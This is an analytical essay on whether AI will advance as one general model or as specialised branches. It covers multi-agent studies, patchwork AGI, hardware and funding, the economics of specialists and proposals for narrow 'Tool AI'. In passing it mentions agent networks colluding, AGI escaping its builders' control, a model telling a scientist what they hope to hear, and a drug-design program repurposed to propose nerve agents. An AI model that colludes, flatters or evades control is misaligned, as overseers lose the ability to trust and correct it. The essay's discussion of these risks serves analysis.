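Drexler suggests matching requests with services by describing both as lists of numbers and choosing the service whose list is most similar to the request's. In a simple example with two numbers, for vision and language, a request to caption a photograph might be (0.6, 0.8). A face recogniser is (1, 0), a translator (0, 1) and a captioning program (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying the request's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each service and adding the results gives scores of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99, so the request goes to the captioning program. If no service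 scores well, the system calls a development service to fill the gap, which takes longer.

Critics doubt that people would settle for a collection of specialised services. A unified agent can consider a whole situation at once, while separate services have to send each other information in messages, which takes time and loses detail. An owner who wants an AI to make money also doesn't want to specify a series of bounded tasks. Weak services are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent, and making them very capable brings back the dangers of such an agent.

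Drexler replies that people value AI for the tasks it does, and that a unified agent would need all the same functions inside it. Combining them in one agent hides the work of coordinating them but doesn't remove it. Coordination can itself be a service, with a single interface for the user. He adds that "comprehensive" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI, so there would be no task that only the agent could do. That definition guarantees that a complete collection can do everything, but it doesn't show that engineers could assemble one as cheaply as they could train one agent.

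Drexler accepts that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He recommends studying how to prevent this. He also thinks people will probably build unified agents eventually, because many want to, but hopes advanced services will by then be available to help control them.

Large language models have weakened part of Drexler's case. In 2019 he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating French. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models show how one system can have broad abilities, which undercuts his argument that unified systems are too complex. But he also pointed out that general models are easy to adapt to bounded roles, so they can supply the services he proposed.

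### From a request to a laboratory test

General models already coordinate other systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of producing a financial report. One agent assigns a second to find company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines their work into a summary. Shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol let a model call tools that other companies have built.

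Protein design is a better example of what specialised systems contribute, because a language model cannot do the central steps well by itself. Suppose a scientist wants a protein that sticks to a virus and stops it from entering cells.

| Step | System | Kind of ability | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what the scientist needs | General model | Social | It targets a part of the virus that plays no role in infection |
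| Divide the work and choose tools | General model | None of the three in particular | It leaves a requirement out of its instructions |
| Propose 10,000 proteins | Design program | Narrow optimisation | The designs exploit flaws in the program's score |
| Predict which will bind and pick 96 | Structure predictor | Narrow optimisation | The predictor has the same blind spots as the design program |
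| Make and test the 96 | Laboratory robot | Embodied, and adaptable if it copes with surprises | An air bubble or a mislabelled tube spoils a measurement |
| Interpret the results and report them | General model | Social, plus general reasoning | It takes noise for success, or tells the scientist what they hope to hear |

Some invented numbers show how much the predictor matters. If 1% of the 10,000 designs bind, 96 chosen at random would include about one that works. A predictor that approves 80% of the good designs and 5% of the bad ones would approve 80 good and 495 bad, so about 13 of 96 chosen at random from the approved designs should work. Now suppose the predictor learned from the same database as the design program and makes many of the same mistakes, so it approves 20% of the bad designs. It would then approve 1,980 bad designs along with the 80 good ones, and only about four of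 the 96 should work.

The robot's test is the most valuable check because it uses real molecules and can catch errors that a program would miss. But it tests only what the general model specified. If the general model misinterpreted the scientist's request, all 13 proteins could pass the test and still bind to the wrong part of the virus.

### Teams of agents against one model

Many systems are teams made up only of language models, which are given different roles. To find out whether this helps, researchers have to account for the extra computation. Five agents that talk for two rounds make about ten model calls, so they might outperform a single call just because they had more attempts.

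Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A majority vote on five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, but after the agents debated, the group's accuracy fell to 71.5%. Across the audit, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons where the study also reported repeated attempts by one model. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared when the team was compared with the repeated attempts instead.

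Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, explain why a team might do worse. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team's members write from the same material. A basic result of information theory states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. In other words, a summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises.

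Tran and Kiela tested this on multi-step questions, such as naming the river that runs through a film director's birthplace. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every token limit except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left room for hardly any reasoning. But the inequality assumes that an agent can use everything in front of it. Real models overlook things in long or messy texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams of agents to catch up in such cases.

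The inequality also assumes that one agent could have all the evidence. Suppose three agents each see a different coin toss and have to work out whether the number of heads is odd. They have to communicate, because the answer depends on all three tosses and can't be guessed any better from one or two. But they may communicate badly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debating agents different pieces of the evidence, they scored worse than random guessing among the four answers.

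Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi considers the budgets only approximately matched. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks, so a team that helps now may later reduce performance.

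Kim and colleagues found that teams amplified errors 17.2-fold when their members worked separately and nobody checked the work, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked it.

Teams may also fail to make use of their best member, which is worrying for a system built around specialists. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organised teams fell short of their expert's performance by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told which member was the expert. They looked for compromises instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. In the protein example, this would be like averaging the general model's answer with the structure predictor's. However, compromising also makes a team harder for a malicious member to mislead.

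### When teams win

The best evidence for teams comes from long tasks in which a program can score every attempt. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave 100 copies of a small language model 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips. The copies worked alone, in ten teams of ten, or in one team of 100, and only the best result counted. Each team had its own forum where members could post their findings. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat the single large team on all four tasks where the researchers tested both.

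They explain this with a formula for the expected best of N attempts:

expected best = μ + σ × a

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is how much scores vary, and *a* grows slowly with N, from 1.54 for ten attempts to 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying the points in a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a σ of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a σ of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The teams' higher average more than makes up for their having fewer attempts. One team of 100 has only a single attempt, so it can't benefit from taking the best of several.

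Dividing work among agents can be better than having one agent work longer. On the same task, two agents working together for six hours did better than one working for 12. At equal cost, teams of the small model also beat five runs of a much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on four of eight tasks. Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a coordinator helped. The results probably differ because an automatic scorer was already checking every attempt in these teams, so a manager had less to contribute.

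Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied teams with a clearer division of labour. A lead model had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it couldn't read. It could create workers that each received only their own subtask and reported back at the end. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, so this comparison doesn't show that they used computation more efficiently.

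On one test, a strong lead model that used cheaper models only to explore the program and to plan got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the cheaper models wrote the code, the result was worse than when the lead worked alone. On another test, which supplied the program's layout in advance, workers helped most with writing code.

None of this is much evidence for separate branches. The agents in the most successful teams were identical copies, so they gained from working in parallel and sharing discoveries, not from being trained for different jobs. Genewein and colleagues likewise observe that specialisation in AI teams is often superficial, because it consists of giving one general model different instructions.

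### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might nevertheless first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. In their view, AGI would then resemble a mature economy more than a machine. Their main argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper specialists that are good enough. Developers will then have reason to build better ways of finding the right agent for each job.

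An AGI made up of many specialised agents might arrive without anyone noticing, because developers can test a single model before they release it, but no one releases the whole network. The network might improve gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinating program. It could also form without a central coordinator, if agents can find one another and pay for skills they lack. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, over a broad enough range of abilities. They would count such a network as AGI even if it hires people for narrow or physical jobs, as long as the AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

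If Tomašev and colleagues are right, testing agents one at a time would miss some dangers. Agents that behave well on their own might collude, or together cause harm that nobody could trace to any of them. The researchers therefore want agents to trade in controlled markets, with audits, reputations and limited access to the outside world.

The idea depends on individual agents falling well short of general intelligence, and this premise has weakened. The paper noted in December 2025 that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR has since reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. A single agent with search and a code interpreter can now write the financial report that was supposed to need four agents. The argument from cost has held up better, but it doesn't require different kinds of AI. A cheap specialist may be a smaller or fine-tuned version of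 the expensive model, in which case the patchwork consists of closely related models.

### Collectives on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, in their June 2026 report for Google DeepMind, consider what collectives might do after AGI exists. They describe four routes to superintelligence. One is adding computing power, which needs no specialists. Millions of copies of one human-level system, each running much faster than a person, might be enough. Another is developing new algorithms, which could include some specialists, because a general system might send subtasks that require superhuman precision to outside programs such as simulators.

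Collectives could be organised like a company or like a market with prices and auctions. A company run by AI might need few layers of management, because its head could talk to every employee directly. Human organisations do well partly because many people work at once and partly because those people know different things. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical language models can benefit from such differences in knowledge.

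Their account of AI that improves AI contains the best argument for a lasting division of labour. They compare three kinds of improvement to human history. Better designs resemble genetic evolution, reusable products such as proofs and software resemble culture, and the third kind is division of labour. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Specialisation might reinforce itself, because it frees up resources, which support more agents and make further specialisation worthwhile.

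But people specialise partly because learning takes years, whereas a language model can change roles in seconds if it already has the knowledge. Genewein and colleagues see arguments on both sides and don't claim to know whether real specialisation will become important.

### One path or several

Two tests can help classify an assembled system. The removal test is to take away the general model and see whether the remaining parts are still useful. The transfer test is to teach one part something new and see whether the others get better at related tasks. Passing on an answer doesn't count as transfer, because a general model can use a structure predictor's results without getting any better at predicting structures.

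| System | What remains without the general model | Whether new skills spread | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one language model | Nothing | Yes, because one update can improve every copy | One |
| A strong lead with cheaper general models as workers | Weaker general models | Partly, if the developer trains them on the same data | One |
| A robot with a reasoning model and a separate model for movement | A machine that follows short instructions | Partly, because the movement model started as a vision-language model | Mostly one |
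| The protein system | Tools that a human biologist could use | Only if developers retrain each part | Several |

The removal test can mislead if it leaves out how the parts were made. Suppose a general model designs and trains a new specialist on request, as in Drexler's development services. The specialist would keep working if the general model were removed, but it would never have existed without that model. It therefore belongs to the general model's line of development, as a fine-tuned copy does. For specialists to remain a separate path, their developers would also have to be able to build them without the general model.

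A system can also change category as models improve. In the protein example, developers could test this by having the general model choose the 96 candidates without the structure predictor. If only one or two of its choices worked, compared with the predictor's 13, the predictor would still supply an ability the general model lacks. If 13 worked, the predictor would be worth keeping only if it were cheaper or faster.

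## How money, hardware, research habits and policy shape the branches

Cost can keep a specialised system in use after a general model has learned to do its job, and it can stop anyone from building a promising system. The field could therefore split or stay together for reasons that have little to do with which design is technically best.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had worked out the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran it too slowly for them to see what it could do. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games, suited it well because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000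 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Chipmakers then design new hardware around the winner. Today's AI chips excel at multiplying large grids of numbers, and a blog post from SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, calls any idea that needs something else "at best a high-risk long shot". Hooker's example is capsule networks, a computer vision design that tracks how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, which is more than most researchers can raise for an unproven idea.

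Text suits these chips because it is compact and can be processed in parallel. A person speaks only about 15 bytes of text a second, while a small colour camera (640 by 480 pixels, 30 pictures a second) produces about 28 million bytes. When a model trains on a passage of 1,000 words, every next word is already known, so the chip can work on all 1,000 predictions at once. A robot that makes ten movements a second needs 100 seconds for 1,000 steps, because it can't see the result of a movement until it has made it. Pezzulo and colleagues think this mismatch has left some forms of intelligence underexplored, and that training machines more like the way animals learn would need both new algorithms and new hardware.

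Recorded video removes the waiting, but it is still bulky. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings on ordinary AI chips. So the hardware lottery penalises learning by acting, which the biological approach depends on, more than it penalises robots in general. It also makes the three branches look more alike than they otherwise might. AlphaFold, language models and robot models all rely on the same kind of multiplication, but this is weak evidence that intelligence requires it, because designs that don't use it have had much less of a chance.

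*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that concentrating on ideas that run well on current hardware speeds up progress on them, as it did for deep learning. But it warns that chips tuned to today's language models could hold back rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful about escaping the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware. It recommends that researchers write algorithms for promising kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make them.

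World Labs (2026), which builds models of three-dimensional spaces, announced in September that it had agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware". Its founder, Fei-Fei Li, will become AMD's chief scientist. The deal could lead to chips that suit world models better. But the two companies began working together by running World Labs' models on AMD's existing GPUs, so the deal could equally tie world models to the hardware that language models already use.

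### Shared tools and benchmarks

A research team that builds on the leading design gets free software, published settings that work, and benchmarks that let reviewers compare its results with everyone else's. A team with a new design has to write its own tools and compete with a design that thousands of people have spent years tuning. Each team can sensibly choose the leading design even if the field would learn more from variety.

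Two studies have measured the resulting concentration. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones but were more influential, and they focused more on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that researchers in most fields of machine learning were concentrating on fewer data sets, though this trend was weaker in language research. More than half of all uses were of data sets from 12 institutions.

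Both studies came out before ChatGPT, so they can't show how much the success of language models has narrowed the field since. More recent figures on computing power are a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. That leaves most of it to other organisations, but these include Google and Meta, which also train large language models.

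Goldfeder and colleagues argue that "homogeneity kills research". They accept that shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but think progress is fastest when researchers explore many different solutions. They think today's language models are probably a local optimum, meaning that small changes can't improve the design much but a very different design would be better. They hope that adopting SAI as the field's goal would encourage variety, because the goal is fast learning in many specialities, whatever the design.

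This is a reasonable worry, but they assert the narrowing without measuring it. Their main evidence that language models are stuck is the argument about compounding errors, which has held up poorly. LeCun also has a stake in this, since he runs a company developing one of the alternatives the paper recommends.

Benchmarks can also help an approach outside the mainstream. In 2012 most computer-vision researchers did not use neural networks. That year, in the field's main competition, a network called AlexNet got 15.3% of the images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and within a few years nearly everyone had switched. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, displaced an older kind of network after 2017 by doing better on standard translation tests. But AlexNet and the transformer both ran well on GPUs and won almost at once. A design that needed five years of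 tuning to beat the leader would probably never get that long, because researchers would take its low early scores as a sign of failure.

### Where the money goes

Investors have put far more into general models than into any alternative. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. By November 2026 it was raising another $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $1.5 trillion when it went public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that some had expected $2 trillion.

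These companies also have customers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and puts its spending commitments at nearly $900 billion. Its losses also grew, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

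Robotics companies raise less. Figure announced more than $1 billion in funding in September 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion, and Physical Intelligence raised $600 million that November, at a valuation of $5.6 billion. Both companies build on vision-language models, which means much of this money goes toward extending general models.

World-model companies are a clearer bet on divergence. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) describes as staking $1.03 billion against large language models. He calls those models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), a report from a conference in July. Odyssey raised $310 million at a $1.45 billion valuation in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). In September, former Google DeepMind researchers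 were seeking up to $700 million for their company Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Some researchers are moving the same way. Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying language models when he began to feel he was hitting a dead end (Associated Press, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

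A billion dollars is enough to test an idea, but not to compete on scale for long. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, AMI Labs' money would last about ten days. If world models turn out to need as much computing power as language models, their developers will have to find much more money or join a larger company, as World Labs has.

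Companion products bring in far less. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app sales, estimated that companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025. This understates the demand, because many people use ChatGPT and other general chatbots for company and pay for them through a general subscription. A separate social branch may therefore struggle commercially, because a start-up training a social agent from scratch would have to compete with a product its customers already use.

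Funding shows what investors expect, and they can be wrong. They may also back rival approaches as a hedge. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in funding Odyssey (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). Chipmakers have a particular reason to back rival approaches, since they can sell chips to the developers of whichever one wins.

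### When a specialist pays for itself

Most businesses choose between a specialist and a general model based on cost, not on a prediction about the future of AI. A specialist that costs F to build and saves s per use pays for itself after F/s uses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer sorts claims with a general model at 4 cents each. A specialised model would cost $300,000 to build and would do the job equally well for 1 cent per claim. At a saving of 3 cents per claim, it would pay for itself after 10 million claims. With a million claims a month, that takes ten months, which looks like a good investment.

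But the calculation assumes that prices stay the same, and they have been falling fast. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

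If the specialist gets cheaper at the same rate, the saving per use shrinks at that rate too. With U uses a year and prices that fall k-fold each year, the saving per use after t years is s × k^(−t), and all the savings the insurer will ever make add up to

total saving = U × s / ln k

With 12 million claims a year and k = 13, the total saving is about $140,000, so the specialist never pays for itself. If the specialist's running cost stayed at 1 cent a claim, the general model would be just as cheap after six and a half months, and the insurer would have saved only about $75,000 by then.

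The formula implies that a specialist is worth building only if it would pay for itself in less than 12/ln k months at today's prices.

| How fast prices fall | Where the estimate comes from | Longest acceptable payback time at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold a year | A competition-level mathematics test | 10.2 months |
| 4.7-fold a year | Any given level of ability, two years after it first appears | 7.8 months |
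| 13-fold a year | Average across five benchmarks | 4.7 months |
| 75-fold a year | A level of ability that has only just appeared | 2.8 months |

The slowest rate comes from earlier research that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites, and the others come from Roodman and Bye. The insurer's specialist pays for itself in ten months, so it is only just worth building at the rate in the first row. A company with ten times as many claims would recover its money in one month and should build the specialist at any of these rates. Falling prices therefore favour specialists for old, very common tasks and general models for new or occasional ones.

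There are several reasons not to apply the rule too strictly. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of a fixed level of ability, but *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. A business that needs the newest model for its task may therefore save more each year by using a specialised system instead. Some of the low prices may also depend on investors' willingness to cover AI companies' losses, which could end. The rule also applies only where a general model can do the job. No language model competes with GenCast at forecasting the weather, so its developers didn't need to ask whether it would be cheaper.

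The cost of building a specialist is falling too. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the most advanced models by a year or less. The insurer could download one and fine-tune it for perhaps $30,000. It would recover that cost in one month, so the specialist would be worth having even if prices fell 75-fold a year. But it would be a copy of a general model, so it wouldn't create a separate path.

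### AI that does AI research

If AI systems take over more of the work of building AI, they could make specialised systems even cheaper, or widen the lead of the companies that own the best general models. In 2026 the leading laboratories gave different accounts of how much of this work AI systems had taken over.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production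 code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted completed tasks and Google DeepMind looked at the overall pace of progress. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent waiting for training runs and four on people's work. If AI does 46% of that work instantly, the project still takes more than eight weeks. A laboratory could easily miss such a gain among the effects of new chips and bigger budgets. AI's effect on research may also be changing quickly. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's contribution to building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

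One argument that automation favours a single path is that AI companies have better access to models and chips. A company can give its own researchers a model months before anyone else can use it, and it has the chips to run the experiments the model generates. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. A university group of ten would need $6 million a year to match that. If the gains go mostly to companies that already believe in large general models, those companies will probably use them to build better general models.

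An agent that can run a training job can build a specialist for a hospital or factory that could never have hired a machine-learning team. Specialists with a measurable objective are especially suitable, because the agent can check its own work. Building many specialists may also be easier to coordinate than building one general model. In an Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers might be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results. A thousand agents working on one model have this problem, but they would hardly have it if each built a different specialist.

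Both effects could happen together, with a few companies developing the general models and many users making specialists from them. Those specialists, like the ones in Drexler's comprehensive services, would still belong to the general models' line of development. Automation would support separate paths only if agents discovered designs that general models can't absorb. They might, because agents have no careers to risk by trying unfashionable ideas, but their experiments would still need funding for chips.

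### Choosing narrow systems for safety

Governments could also split the field on purpose. Even if one general model were the best way to get every ability, people might decide it was too dangerous to build and settle for separate systems.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for building "Tool AI" instead of AGI, which it defines as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Aguirre considers each of the three traits manageable without the others. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous, and a chatbot that checks with a person before every step is general but not autonomous. A system with all three at the level of top human experts could replace people entirely, and Aguirre doubts that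 anyone could control something that people can neither understand nor predict. Tool AI can be very capable as long as it avoids the full combination and its makers can control it.

Aguirre would first require companies to account for the computing power they use to train and run AI, then set hard limits on both uses. Because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, governments could enforce the limits through those companies, partly with security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care. The law would protect developers of more limited systems from this liability. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive proof of safety before anyone could build or release them.

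Microsoft has made a milder version of the case. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, rejected the idea of an unbounded, highly autonomous system. He proposed superhuman systems that work on particular problems within set limits, with medical diagnosis as a leading example. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must allow itself to be shut down and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027.

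Those rules restrict what a model may do without permission, and a very general model could obey all of them. Aguirre's Tool AI can be general too, provided it isn't also highly autonomous and superhuman. So neither proposal requires narrow systems, though both would push the field towards them, mainly because a limited task makes it easier to check what a system will do.

Aguirre accepts that countries and companies race to build AGI because they fear losing to rivals if they hold back. Aguirre considers this fear misguided, because AGI would take power from whoever built it and leave no winner. This argument can persuade only people who expect to lose control. A government that thinks it can control AGI, or that its rivals can, still has a reason to race. Aguirre therefore wants binding international agreements that, like those on nuclear weapons, rest on each side's self-interest. These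 agreements would have to overcome strong financial interests, since one company with nearly $900 billion in spending commitments has planned on selling something very general.

Liability would give companies a reason to make their systems safer without a treaty, but only up to the amount they can pay. If a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, its owner should expect to pay an average of $100 million a year. A company worth $10 billion could pay at most $10 billion, so its incentive would be only a tenth as large. Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap if insurers were willing to cover such risks.

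Limits on computing power are harder to enforce than the small number of chipmakers suggests. A fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed about threefold a year. At that rate, the permitted amount would be enough in just over two years for work that takes ten times as much today, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. They would also have trouble with models that are already public, since open models that run on home computers trail the best by a year or less. The limits would still slow the largest training runs, where Aguirre expects the greatest danger, but only for a limited time.

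Regulators would also have to decide what counts as general. AlphaEvolve uses a general model to produce narrow programs, and a network of narrow agents might do everything that AGI could. Aguirre would allow people to combine tools into sophisticated systems as long as humans still oversee them. That seems the right test, but applying it requires inspecting how people use the tools together, which is much harder than counting chips.

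Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described changing a drug-design program to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. Aguirre would reply that a tool like this needs a person to misuse it, so societies can control access and materials, as they do with other dangerous technologies. The proposal's tiers of regulation can cover such tools if they depend on how much harm a system could do and don't treat narrowness as proof of safety.

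Choosing narrow systems also means giving up more now than it did in March 2025, when Aguirre argued that tools could deliver the scientific benefits people hope to get from AGI. AlphaFold was good evidence for that argument, but general models have since produced most of the striking new results in mathematics. A government that wanted those results without AGI would have to allow broad models and limit their autonomy, or fund specialised systems until they caught up. Limiting broad models would keep the field on one path under tighter control, while funding specialised systems would create a separate path that, on present evidence, the market would not have built.
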